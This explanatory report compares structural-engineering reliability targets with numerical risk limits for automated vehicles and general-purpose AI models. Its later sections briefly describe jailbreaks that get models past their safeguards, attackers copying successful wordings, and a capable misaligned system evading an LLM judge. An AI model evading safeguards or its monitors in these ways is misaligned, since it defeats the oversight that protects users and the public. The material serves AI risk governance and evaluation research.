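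The lower the calculated failure probability, the rarer a mistake must be for engineers to ignore it. At the Eurocode's annual target of 1 in 770,000, a mistake that raised a structure's failure probability to 1 in 6 would double the average across all structures even if it affected only about one in 120,000 of them.

Larger partial factors give little protection against such mistakes. The Eurocode's 10% increase in loads for its most important structures makes members about 10% stronger. In the steel example, this cuts the failure probability by a factor of 11 if the builder uses the right steel, but only from 1 in 6 to 1 in 16 with the wrong steel. In an article for the Institution of Structural Engineers, Thorburn and MacArthur argued that too much emphasis on partial factors "disguises the real risk of failure". They held that adjusting the factors mainly affects serviceability and economy,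 while gross error is the greatest danger to the public.

Some failures happen because the whole profession is unaware of a danger. Thoft-Christensen's past examples are metal fatigue, brittle fracture and the deterioration of concrete made with high-alumina cement. Engineers cannot check for a kind of failure that nobody has recognised, so Thoft-Christensen expects occasional failures like these to continue.

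### How many failures come from human error?

*Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety* (Ren, Terwel and van Gelder, 2023) reviews 216 publications and reports that many studies attribute 60–90% of structural failures to human error. Thoft-Christensen describes an older study of 120 building failures, which found that over 60% were due to inexperience. In about half, the main cause was that somebody had not understood the relevant design concept, such as the need to stop a slender steel beam from twisting sideways.

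These percentages depend on where an investigation stops. Ren and colleagues complain that investigators in construction usually stop when they find a mistake, without asking what led to it. A firm may have set aside too little money for checking, or planned the project so badly that its engineers were overloaded. Aviation and the nuclear industry have done more to treat errors as symptoms of such problems. Researchers have developed ways to include human error in reliability calculations, for example by changing a strength's distribution or adding a new limit state, but structural engineers rarely use them.

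Proske (2023), in *Development of Safety in Structural Standards*, reports that lack of knowledge caused more than half of bridge collapses before 1900 and causes almost none today, while the share due to natural hazards has risen from about 5% to 30%. Proske concludes that poor design and quality control now play a minor role in industrialised countries, compared with developing countries and earlier times, and that most collapses come from extreme events such as floods and earthquakes.

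Part of the disagreement may be about classification. If a flood washes away a bridge with shallow foundations, one investigator may blame the flood and another the designer. The surveys show that causes that the calculation leaves out are common, but they do not support a precise percentage of failures caused by error.

### Calculated and observed failure rates

Proske and Schmid (2022), in *Comparison of the Collapse Frequency and Failure Probability of Buildings*, compared the results of 21 published calculations with the rate at which buildings collapse worldwide. Proske later made the same comparison for other structures, using the median of each set of figures:

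| Structure | Calculated failure probability per year | Observed collapse rate per year | Calculated divided by observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, without earthquakes and floods | 1 in 94,000 | 1 in 300,000 | 3.2 |
| Tunnels | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 4,700 | 2.5 |
| Bridges | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 8,500 | 1.7 |
| Retaining walls | 1 in 740 | 1 in 1,200 | 1.7 |
| Dams | 1 in 2,900 | 1 in 3,300 | 1.1 |
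| Nuclear power plants | 1 in 49,000 | 1 in 43,000 | 0.9 |

Most of the calculated rates are higher than the observed ones, even though the observed collapses include those due to human error and most calculations do not. If human error caused 60–90% of building collapses, the causes that the calculations cover would account for only 10–40%. The calculated rate would be roughly 8 to 32 times the observed rate for those causes.

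One explanation is that the two rates measure different events. A calculated failure means one member passes a limit state, whereas a collapse brings down all or part of the building. Hidden safety in the codes also makes real structures stronger than calculated. Proske gives quality assurance as another explanation.

The comparison for buildings is rough. The calculated probabilities range from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 billion billion per year, and Proske and Schmid acknowledge that the studies are not a representative sample. They also did not separate buildings by age or design code.

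The observed collapse rates do not match the codes' targets either. Buildings collapse about 2.5 times as often as the Eurocode's annual target for an ordinary structural member would suggest, and bridges about 1,200 times as often as the target for the highest class, which includes major bridges, would suggest. Most of these structures are older than the Eurocodes, and floods cause many of the bridge collapses. Even so, the target is a very poor forecast of how often existing bridges collapse.

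Deaths from structural failure are nonetheless rare. Thoft-Christensen reports that structural failures in Britain killed an average of 14 people a year in the early 1970s, about half of them during construction. The average annual risk was about 1 in 10 million per person. Calgaro and Gulvanessian give a similar British figure of 1 in 7 million, compared with 1 in 250,000 for building fires in Australia and about 1 in 3,300 for road accidents in the United States.

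Calgaro and Gulvanessian argue from such figures that the reliability of Eurocode designs is acceptable. The figures are good evidence that buildings were safe, but that safety came from the whole system, including checking, inspection and maintenance. They cannot show whether 3.8 is the right target reliability index, because a country with the same partial factors but more careless builders would have more deaths.

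### Checking, inspection and testing

Since the targets assume that somebody prevents gross errors, the codes have separate rules for doing so. In an annex to EN 1990, BSI's text recommends more independent checks as the consequences of failure increase:

| Class | Who checks the design | Who inspects the construction |
|---|---|---|
| Low consequences | The person who prepared it | The people doing the work |
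| Medium | Someone else, under the organisation's procedures | The organisation, under its own procedures |
| High | A different organisation | A third party |

For the highest class, the annex normally prefers such measures to a 10% increase in the loads. In the steel example, if an independent inspector catches nine out of ten deliveries of the wrong steel, failures from that mistake fall tenfold, whereas increasing the loads reduces them by a factor of about 2.5 and requires more steel in every member. Checking can also be worthwhile where extra strength is not. For example, the annex allows lighting poles and masts to have the lowest reliability class for reasons of economy and still get stricter supervision.

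The annex is only informative, so each country decides whether to make it binding. Denmark's national annex, *DS/EN 1990 DK NA:2021* (Danish Standards, 2021), makes both this annex and the one on robustness mandatory.

Material tests check whether the material on site is as strong as the calculation assumes. The code requires designers to specify a cautious strength that they expect the material to meet, and the supplier later has to show that it does, for example by crushing sample cubes. Builders can also test piles as they install them, and engineers can load a finished structure to see how far it bends.

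Thoft-Christensen notes that tests are never completely effective if a property can only be measured by destroying the sample, because the material used in the structure has never itself been tested. Concrete can also change between sampling and use. Stricter inspection can justify a lower partial factor, but the structure then uses less material without becoming more reliable.

### Robustness

Some accidents will happen despite every check, so codes also try to limit the damage. These rules grew out of the 1968 collapse at Ronan Point, where a gas explosion in one flat blew out a load-bearing wall and caused disproportionate damage, bringing down an entire corner of the tower.

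The JCSS's *Annex A* covers robustness against events such as fires, explosions and human errors, and it lists several strategies. A designer can make an explosion less likely, shield the structure from it, make the members strong enough to withstand it, limit how far the damage spreads, or reduce the harm from a collapse. Making the members strong enough is usually extremely expensive. Limiting the spread means accepting the loss of some members but providing other paths for the load.

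Simulating every possible accident would be ideal, but it is very complicated, and impossible for accidents that nobody foresees. The JCSS therefore offers a simpler check in which the designer assumes that a beam or column has been destroyed, whatever the cause. The rest of the structure must then carry its normal loads, with a specified reliability, until workers can repair the damage.

The reliability that the damaged structure needs depends on how likely it is to lose the member. Suppose a column has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of being destroyed, and the designer wants the annual probability of a resulting collapse to be at most 1 in a million. The damaged building can then have at most a 1 in 100 chance of collapsing before it is repaired, which corresponds to a β of 2.3. The estimate of 1 in 10,000 is the weak point, because it has to cover causes the designer has not thought of.

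The JCSS recommends this check especially for unconventional structures, because very large structures, new materials and new design concepts are more likely to fail in ways that nobody has considered. For conventional buildings, the JCSS thinks it is more rational to directly address as many known dangers as possible, with sprinklers against fire, barriers against vehicles and quality assurance against mistakes. Neither approach covers terrorism or war, which the JCSS excludes because a sufficiently destructive attack can always succeed.

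### A changing climate

Load models are based on past measurements, so they can be wrong about the future even if nobody makes a mistake. After extreme floods in 2002, 2006, 2011 and 2013, engineers proposed raising the design flood on the River Elbe from 4,000 to 4,545 cubic metres per second, according to Proske. Better knowledge can also lead to stricter design requirements, even when the danger has not changed. By today's standards, only about 15% of Switzerland's 2.5 million structures are adequately designed for earthquakes, because the rules before 2003 were too weak.

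Climate change makes past records a poorer guide to the future. In *Uncertain Climate Futures* (JCSS, 2025), the statement from a June 2025 workshop, more than 50 specialists from 14 countries agreed that present methods of designing and maintaining structures "are becoming insufficient". They expect that structures built now will most likely not meet society's requirements near the end of their service lives, 50 to 150 years from now.

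The participants called the uncertainties "deep". Nobody knows how far the world will cut its greenhouse gas emissions, and passing a tipping point could change the weather abruptly. They also found that engineers deal with the problem in too many different ways, and that academic methods are not yet ready for general use.

Suppose the mean of the example beam's largest yearly load effect rises steadily by 10% over 50 years, from 120 to 132, while the scatter stays the same. Over that period, the beam's annual β falls from 3.2 to 2.7, and its annual failure probability becomes nearly five times as high. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 50 years is about 8%, compared with 3.4% under a constant load. The usual formula for converting an annual β into a 50-year one no longer applies, because it assumes the same failure probability every year.

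Under the degree-of-belief interpretation, β can fall before the weather changes. If climate research made engineers less certain about the load and they raised its standard deviation from 15 to 20, the beam's β would fall from 3.2 to 2.8. The Bayesian method can handle this in principle, but experts first have to agree on the new distribution, which is difficult when climate projections differ so much.

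The workshop set up a JCSS task force that is expected to run for four years. Its goal is a new basis for design that uses several climate models, allows for revision as new data arrive, and works for everyday buildings as well as large projects.

| Deadline | Planned result |
|---|---|
| End of 2025 | An action plan |
| Year 2 | JCSS documents on theory and methods |
| Year 3 | A new ISO standard or an addition to ISO 2394 |
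| End of year 4 | Eurocode amendments or advice for national documents, plus guidelines and examples for engineers |

Counted from the workshop, the fourth year ends in mid-2029. The second-generation Eurocodes will fully replace the first in March 2028, so any amendments on this timetable will probably arrive after engineers have started using the new codes.

Similar work is under way in the United States. In August 2026, NIST published a workshop report by Obeysekera, Goupil and colleagues in *Forward-Looking Codes and Standards*. Goupil, of the American Society of Civil Engineers, had also taken part in the Copenhagen workshop. The NIST report recommends research on design loads, service life, structural strength and how it declines with age. It also covers nonstationary reliability, which means calculating failure probabilities when loads and strengths change over time.

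## Which rules for AI systems state an acceptable probability of harm?

Few rules for AI systems set a numerical limit on acceptable harm. The clearest example is in a footnote to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the conditions for type approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU. Type approval is the official check that a vehicle model must pass before it goes on sale. The footnote gives manufacturers an "indicative aggregated acceptance criteria of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation", or one death in 10 million hours, as a level that "could be considered" for bringing an automated driving system to market.

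### One death in 10 million hours

The Commission based the number on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars, much as the first American reliability targets were based on existing buildings. The rate is the number of deaths divided by the hours that vehicles spend on the road. If a region's vehicles run for a billion hours a year and 100 people die in accidents, the rate is 10⁻⁷ deaths per vehicle-hour.

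The rate includes everyone killed in accidents that involve the vehicle, including pedestrians and people in other cars. A robotaxi running 10 hours a day would operate for 3,650 hours a year, so at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a fleet of 1,500 would be involved in slightly more than one death every two years.

The regulation is binding, but this number is optional. A manufacturer can use another metric or method if it shows that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must define its own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data (where available), the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art in technology.

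The European Commission defines risk as unreasonable if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. An approval authority examines the manufacturer's safety argument and runs spot checks and tests. Approval means that the authority considers the remaining risk acceptable, but the manufacturer stays responsible for safety over the system's lifetime.

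The JRC, which also produced the background report on the Eurocodes, published voluntary guidance on the regulation, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024). The guidance calls the footnote "merely one example" of how to use accident data and accepts other measures, including deaths per kilometre or per trip, injuries, collisions and the energy of an impact.

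Setting a limit per hour rather than per kilometre can change how strict it is. A limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour equals 5 deaths per billion kilometres for a shuttle that averages 20 kilometres an hour, but 1.25 for a truck that averages 80, so it is four times as strict per kilometre for the truck.

Ciuffo and colleagues also point out that the number describes the whole transport system, so it may not suit a particular vehicle, country or type of road. They suggest that manufacturers compare automated vehicles with their conventional counterparts, for example robotaxis with taxis, and automated depot-to-depot trucks with ordinary trucks. If the data are too coarse for this, manufacturers can use expert judgement. The guidance adds that the public may be less willing to accept crashes by automated vehicles than by conventional ones, and that tightening the criteria over time may be good practice.

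The European Commission amended the regulation in March 2026 but did not change the footnote. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) changes some definitions and assessment rules and adds an annex on automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. The amendment prepares for large-scale production of these cars, whereas the existing scheme for driverless vehicles allows only 1,500 registrations of each type per year.

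The new annex does not set a fatality rate. Cars that park themselves must not exceed 30 kilometres an hour and must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in their path. The approval authority sets the criteria for passing each test. Omitting a fatality rate is sensible for car parks, because an average from motorways and country roads would be a poor guide to acceptable risk there.

### Human drivers as the yardstick

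The United Nations adopted its first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of a Global Technical Regulation and a UN Regulation, which the vehicle-rules website GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as number 185. Both require a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is safe enough.

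The law firm Sidley Austin writes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft Global Technical Regulation used this approach instead of "a single, bright-line performance metric". A UN session report on GlobalAutoRegs describes both drafts as relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use than on strict pass/fail criteria. The newest international rules therefore put less weight on a numerical limit than the EU's footnote does.

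Most rules on automated driving define acceptable risk by comparison with human drivers. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, examined four sets of European, UN and national rules and found that none defines "safety" or "risk" explicitly. The human drivers they use for comparison also differ:

| Rule | Required level of safety |
|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | No riskier than a manually driven vehicle in comparable services |
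| UN Regulation 157 | No riskier than a competently and carefully driven vehicle |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | At least as safe as careful and competent human drivers |
| German approval rules | No danger to life in some passages, no more than the usual local risk in another, and safer than human drivers in a third |

Nolte and colleagues criticise the German rules most strongly. The passages that require no danger to life would, if taken literally, prohibit automated vehicles, because no vehicle in traffic is free of risk.

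An average driver can be much more dangerous than a careful one. Suppose that drunk, speeding and distracted drivers account for a tenth of driving hours but half of deaths, and that the overall rate is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. The remaining drivers have a rate of 0.5 / 0.9 × 10⁻⁷, or about 5.6 × 10⁻⁸. In this example, an automated vehicle that just matched average traffic would be nearly twice as dangerous as a careful driver. Ciuffo and colleagues raise the same problem and suggest that manufacturers could set a more ambitious threshold to compensate.

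Comparing machines with people, like calibrating a new building code to an old one, uses a risk the public already lives with as the benchmark, but that risk may be too high. The comparison also requires a human activity that closely resembles what the machine does, and records of how often people get it wrong.

### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

General-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have no such counterpart. The same model can write software, tutor a child and help a chemist, and the worst harms people fear from it have never happened.

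The EU's AI Act sets no numerical limit on the probability of harm, either for these models or for the systems it classes as "high-risk", such as software for screening job applicants. For high-risk systems, Article 9(5) requires risk management after which the remaining risk, from each hazard and overall, "is judged to be acceptable". The Act sorts AI systems into risk categories, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains that these categories are not limits on risk, because the Act does not define them by the likelihood and severity of harm.

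The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. This threshold measures training compute, and exceeding it brings extra duties but does not make the model unacceptable. Koessler and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds only as a first filter, because training compute is easy to measure but a very imperfect guide to risk.

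The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to do so. Independent experts drafted the chapter, and signing the Code is voluntary. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that signing has a legal advantage, because EU regulators will presume that companies that follow the Code comply with the Act.

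Under the Code, a company identifies the systemic risks from its model and estimates the probability and severity of each. The estimate can be a number, a range or a word. The Code's examples include "moderate", "critical" and a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros. The company can release or continue developing the model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary restrict or withdraw the model.

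The company also decides what "acceptable" means. For each risk, it normally has to define tiers that are measurable and based on the model's capabilities. It can add other measures, such as estimates of risk. At least one tier must be above the model's present level, so that the company has a limit in place before a model reaches it. The company then has to justify how its tiers keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. If tiers don't suit a risk, it can use other criteria, except for four risks that every signatory has to assess:

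- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The company also has to add a safety margin, which should account for uncertainty about the source of the risk, the assessment and the safeguards. A model may become more capable after testing, testers may not have brought out its full ability, or users may find ways around its safeguards.

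Suppose a company decides that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can solve 50% of the problems in a test of dangerous biological knowledge. If the company thinks its testers could miss up to 10 percentage points of the model's ability, it should act when the measured score reaches 40%. This 10-point margin has the same purpose as a partial safety factor, but the Code gives no formula for setting it. Two companies with the same model and the same test could choose margins of 5 and 20 points, and each could argue that its margin was appropriate.

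CSET sees a benefit in setting the criteria in advance, because a company then can't easily relax its standards when it wants to release a model. But outsiders may have trouble judging whether those standards were strict enough. Companies give the EU's AI Office their full frameworks and a report on each model, but they only have to publish summaries, and only under limited conditions.

### Company safety frameworks

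Companies had begun to write such criteria before the Code existed. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They could define these thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or other factors, and most have used capabilities.

A capability threshold specifies an ability and the safeguards it triggers. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is unusually precise. A model would reach it if it helped produce a new generation of models in one-fifth the time that comparable progress took in 2024, and kept up that pace for several months. Meta's threshold for cyberattacks covers a model that could break into a well-protected corporate network without human help.

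Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared 12 company frameworks with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on 65 criteria. Totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. On defining how much risk the company would tolerate, Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%. The other nine scored below 10%.

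None of the 12 frameworks expressed the company's risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. Some did describe the harm that the company wanted to prevent:

| Company | Description of the harm |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism |
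| Meta | A list of catastrophic outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", without a definition |

OpenAI and xAI defined what structural codes call a consequence class, but no target reliability. An engineer who knows that a stadium's collapse could kill thousands still needs an acceptable probability of collapse to decide how strong to make the roof.

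The safeguards were equally hard to measure. For example, no company stated the highest acceptable success rate for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The companies also did not show convincingly that their capability thresholds and safeguards together would keep the risk within their tolerances.

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which promotes this kind of risk management, and took their criteria largely from a framework that some of them had helped write. They acknowledge that the scoring involves judgement and covers companies' promises rather than their actions. The lack of a stated probability is a firmer finding than the scores, because anyone can check it against the text.

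The evaluation describes the frameworks as of late 2025, but companies revise them often. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Stelling and colleagues had found that some earlier revisions weakened commitments without a clear explanation.

These frameworks now have some legal force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish theirs and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation. But the law holds a company to its own framework, so companies can comply more easily if they keep their commitments vague.

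International agreements have not set an acceptable probability of harm either. In November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no common risk limits, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

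### What a capability threshold leaves out

A capability threshold limits risk only indirectly. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that it mainly captures whether harm is possible and often neglects how likely it is. The likelihood also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it, and how well society can defend itself. A model that a company keeps on a secure server poses a different risk from an identical one that anybody can download.

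Many companies also judge a new model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to a baseline. The baseline may be the company's previous model, a competitor's model or what people can do without AI. In the versions that Stelling and colleagues examined, OpenAI and Anthropic had clauses that let them consider competitors' practices. Anthropic reasoned that if another developer had already released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, its own model would add little risk.

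That can be true of each release while the total risk still grows. If each of 20 successive models increases the overall risk by 5% over the one before, the risk ends up at 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7 times its original level. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this "boiling frog" effect. The rules on automated driving also use a comparison, but their baseline, human driving, is more stable because a new robotaxi does not make human drivers more dangerous.

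### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

In a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first define risk thresholds, which are limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. Companies would then use these limits to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions about particular models.

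The link between the two is a risk model, which describes the steps from a model's capability to actual harm. The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose that the limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a model enables a biological attack. Experts estimate that 20 groups a year would try to use the model for this purpose and that its safeguards would stop 95% of them, so on average one group a year would get help. The model may then raise a group's chance of success by at most 0.1 percentage points:

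20 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.001.

The company would set the capability threshold at the test result where experts expect the model to give that much help. If better safeguards stopped 99.5% of the groups, the company could let the model raise the chance of success by up to 1 percentage point, and could set a higher threshold.

Code committees and structural designers divide their work in a similar way. Koessler and colleagues take their precedent from American nuclear regulation, where the regulator uses its safety goals to decide whether all plants need a new safety measure. They note that most industries use risk limits more directly, by comparing each project's estimated risk with the limit.

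They give five arguments for having a risk threshold at all:

- It concerns the harm that society cares about, whereas a capability may turn out to be harmless.
- It can use the same unit for different dangers, such as deaths or dollars, so that a company doesn't spend heavily on one risk while neglecting a larger one.
- It ties an estimate to a decision, so that nobody can produce the estimate and then ignore it.
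- It stops a company from deciding after the fact that whatever risk it found is acceptable.
- It leaves companies free to choose their safety measures, which is useful while the technology is changing quickly.

The second argument is weaker than the others. Koessler and colleagues concede that a company could spend its safety budget consistently by comparing risk estimates, without setting any limit.

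### Figures from aviation and nuclear power

Koessler and colleagues borrow their examples of numerical limits from older industries. The table sets these beside the European figures for driving and buildings.

| Field | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour | Failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing |
| UK nuclear industry, unacceptable | Above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year | Death of a member of the public |
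| UK nuclear industry, broadly acceptable | Below 10⁻⁶ per plant-year | Death of a member of the public |
| EU automated driving (example only) | 10⁻⁷ per hour of operation | Deaths in accidents involving the vehicle |
| Eurocode, ordinary building | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per year | A structural member passing an ultimate limit state |

The aviation figure is 100 times lower than the driving figure, but it counts failures rather than deaths. If each failure kills all 150 people on an aircraft, 10⁻⁹ failures per hour means 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, which is more than the driving figure. Each passenger's risk of death is still only one in a billion per hour.

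If a risk falls between the two nuclear figures, the operator has to reduce it as far as reasonably practicable. The upper figure, from guidance that the British nuclear regulator issued in 2020, is ten times the limit that Vrouwenvelder and colleagues listed for the industry in 2001. So even for one industry in one country, the limit depends on the source and on exactly what the figure covers.

A limit for AI would need an equally clear unit. Suppose a regulator allows each new model a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If ten companies each release four models a year, one year's models could together have about a 1 in 250 chance per year of causing one. The total would keep rising as long as older models stayed in use. A limit for all models together would avoid this, but the regulator would have to divide the permitted risk among competing companies.

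### Objections to numerical limits

The main objection to numerical limits is that risks from AI are extremely hard to estimate, so it may be impossible to verify whether a model meets one. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions rather than determine them. A company whose model exceeded a threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests, instead of automatically stopping the release. Koessler and colleagues would give the thresholds more weight if estimates became more reliable.

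A numerical limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Even if the limit is fixed in advance, a company that wants to release a model can still change its assumptions about attackers or safeguards. In the biological example, assuming 10 groups instead of 20 would halve the calculated risk. Structural codes restrict this freedom by prescribing characteristic loads, and Australia's code board also prescribes the probability models. An AI regulator would have to do something similar, or have someone other than the developer make the estimate.

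Another objection is that the same ability in a general-purpose AI can do both harm and good. A model that helps scientists develop medicines may also help terrorists develop toxins, so a limit that counts only the harm could keep a very useful model off the market. Koessler and colleagues would therefore also consider benefits, the cost of safeguards and the uncertainty about all of these when choosing the limit. That requires value judgements about which people disagree, and Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate people to make them. Ziosi and colleagues warn that standard cost-benefit analysis works poorly with such high uncertainty and with harms that are hard to express in money.

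Some harms may be impossible to express as probabilities. A model can discriminate against job applicants or violate other fundamental rights without causing an accident that can be counted, and tests of its capabilities may not reveal these harms. Ziosi and colleagues report that some researchers have proposed thresholds for such harms, while others see serious conceptual problems with expressing a violation of rights as a level of risk. One suggestion is that panels including members of the public help set the criteria.

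## Can the structural method work for AI systems?

The structural method could partly work for a narrow AI system, such as software that drives a car within a defined area, but it suits general-purpose models much less well. It relies on seven conditions that ordinary buildings meet at least roughly:

| Condition | Ordinary building | Automated vehicle | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure has a clear definition | Yes | Yes | Only for some harms |
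| Experts share probability models | Largely | In part | No |
| Demand and capacity are separable | Yes | In part | Rarely |
| The environment is stable | Mostly | Mostly | No |
| Long experience anchors the target | Yes | Yes, from human driving | No |
| Items are many, similar and separate | Yes | Similar, but they share software | Copies are identical |
| Consequences have a limit | Yes | Yes, for each crash | Unknown |

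### Defining a failure

Failure is fairly easy to define for an automated vehicle, since the obvious case is a fatal crash. Under the EU rules, each vehicle is also assessed within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and conditions the manufacturer designed it for.

A chatbot has no such domain, and people can disagree about whether an answer is harmful. Researchers who need to count thousands of failures usually have another language model judge the answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a judge that scores each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. They acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, and that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could cause harm that the judge misses.

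*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares three definitions of failure. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, a broader one adds cases where the model did not refuse, and the broadest adds gibberish. The paper forecasts the number of failures by multiplying the failure probability by the number of requests, so the forecast depends on the definition. Structural codes give a sagging floor and a collapse separate limit states with separate targets. A code for AI could likewise give gibberish and weapons instructions their own limit states and targets.

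### Per request, per user or per year?

A failure rate for a model also needs a unit, just as a β needs a reference period. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If each makes ten requests a week, that is 12 billion requests, and a failure rate of one in a billion requests means about 12 failures a week. Ten is probably too low, since *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier et al., 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day, or more than 17.5 billion a week.

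With ten requests per user, the same model has very different reliability indices depending on the unit:

| Unit | Probability of at least one failure | β |
|---|---|---|
| One request | 1 in a billion | 6.0 |
| One user for a year (520 requests) | 1 in 1.9 million | 4.9 |
| All users for a week | 99.9994% | −4.4 |

The right unit for measuring risk depends on who a failure harms. If a failure is bad medical advice that harms only the person who asked, the risk per user is a sensible measure, and a β of 4.9 is slightly stricter than the Eurocode's annual target for an ordinary building. If a failure is a working recipe for a weapon, the total risk across all requests matters. Keeping the chance of one or more such answers in a year below 1 in 1,000 would require a failure rate below about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ per request.

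Counting failures per attempt is often more useful. If one request in a million is a serious attempt to get weapons instructions, there are 12,000 attempts a week, and 12 failures a week means that 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds. The failure rate per request is only one in a billion, but someone deciding whether the model's safeguards are adequate needs the rate per attempt.

### How much testing does a small probability need?

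Suppose that testers run n independent trials without a failure. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

This drops to 5% when np is about 3. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n.

| Claim to support | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 attempts | 3,000 attempts |
| 1 in 100,000 requests | 300,000 requests |
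| 10⁻⁷ fatal crashes per hour | 30 million hours |
| 1 in a billion requests | 3 billion requests |

A fleet of 1,500 robotaxis, each running 10 hours a day, would take about five and a half years to drive 30 million hours. A single fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours. The manufacturer would update the software many times during that time, so the early hours would count only if later versions were at least as safe.

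Structural engineers would face the same problem if they had to prove reliability by waiting for collapses. To support the Eurocode's annual target for an ordinary building, they would need about 2.3 million building-years without a failure. Instead, they study strength and load separately. At the example beam's most probable failure point, neither the low strength (about 1 in 190) nor the high load (about 1 in 36) is very rare, so engineers can observe both and calculate how often they coincide. The calculation is valid because the load does not depend on the strength. For example, snow does not fall more heavily on weak roofs.

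Vehicle manufacturers can do something similar. Suppose that a pedestrian steps out at a dangerous distance once in 10,000 hours, and that the vehicle fails to avoid a fatal collision in 1 of 1,000 such cases. The rate of fatal crashes is then 10⁻⁷ per hour. To support the second number, testers need 3,000 successful runs on a track or in a simulator, instead of 30 million hours on the road. The result depends on the quality of the list of dangerous situations and of the simulator, and the guidance from Ciuffo and colleagues has appendices on both. The two numbers are also not fully independent, because a vehicle that drives too fast or brakes oddly gets into more dangerous situations.

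With a general-purpose model, the demand is what people ask and the capacity is the model's ability to respond safely. Many people ask ordinary questions, but attackers look for the model's weaknesses. Once somebody finds a wording that gets past the safeguards, others can copy it. The demand then shifts towards where the capacity is lowest, so multiplying separately measured probabilities for demand and capacity would underestimate the risk.

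### Forecasting failures that testers have not seen

Researchers can estimate small probabilities without running millions of trials. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a model can give different answers to the same query. Each query therefore has its own probability of producing a harmful answer, even if the first few answers are harmless. The most dangerous queries account for much of the risk, and a larger set of queries usually includes more dangerous ones.

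Jones and colleagues found that the probability of a harmful answer to the worst query in a set grows in a fairly regular way as the set gets larger. If p is that probability, the logarithm of 1/p tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the set becomes ten times as large. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. The logarithm has fallen from 8 to 6, or by a quarter. Two more tenfold increases would reduce it to 4.5 and then about 3.4, so the worst of 100,000 queries should have about a 1 in 2,400 chance of producing a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten most dangerous queries in a test set. Their method is based on extreme value theory, which is also the source of the Gumbel distribution used in structural engineering.

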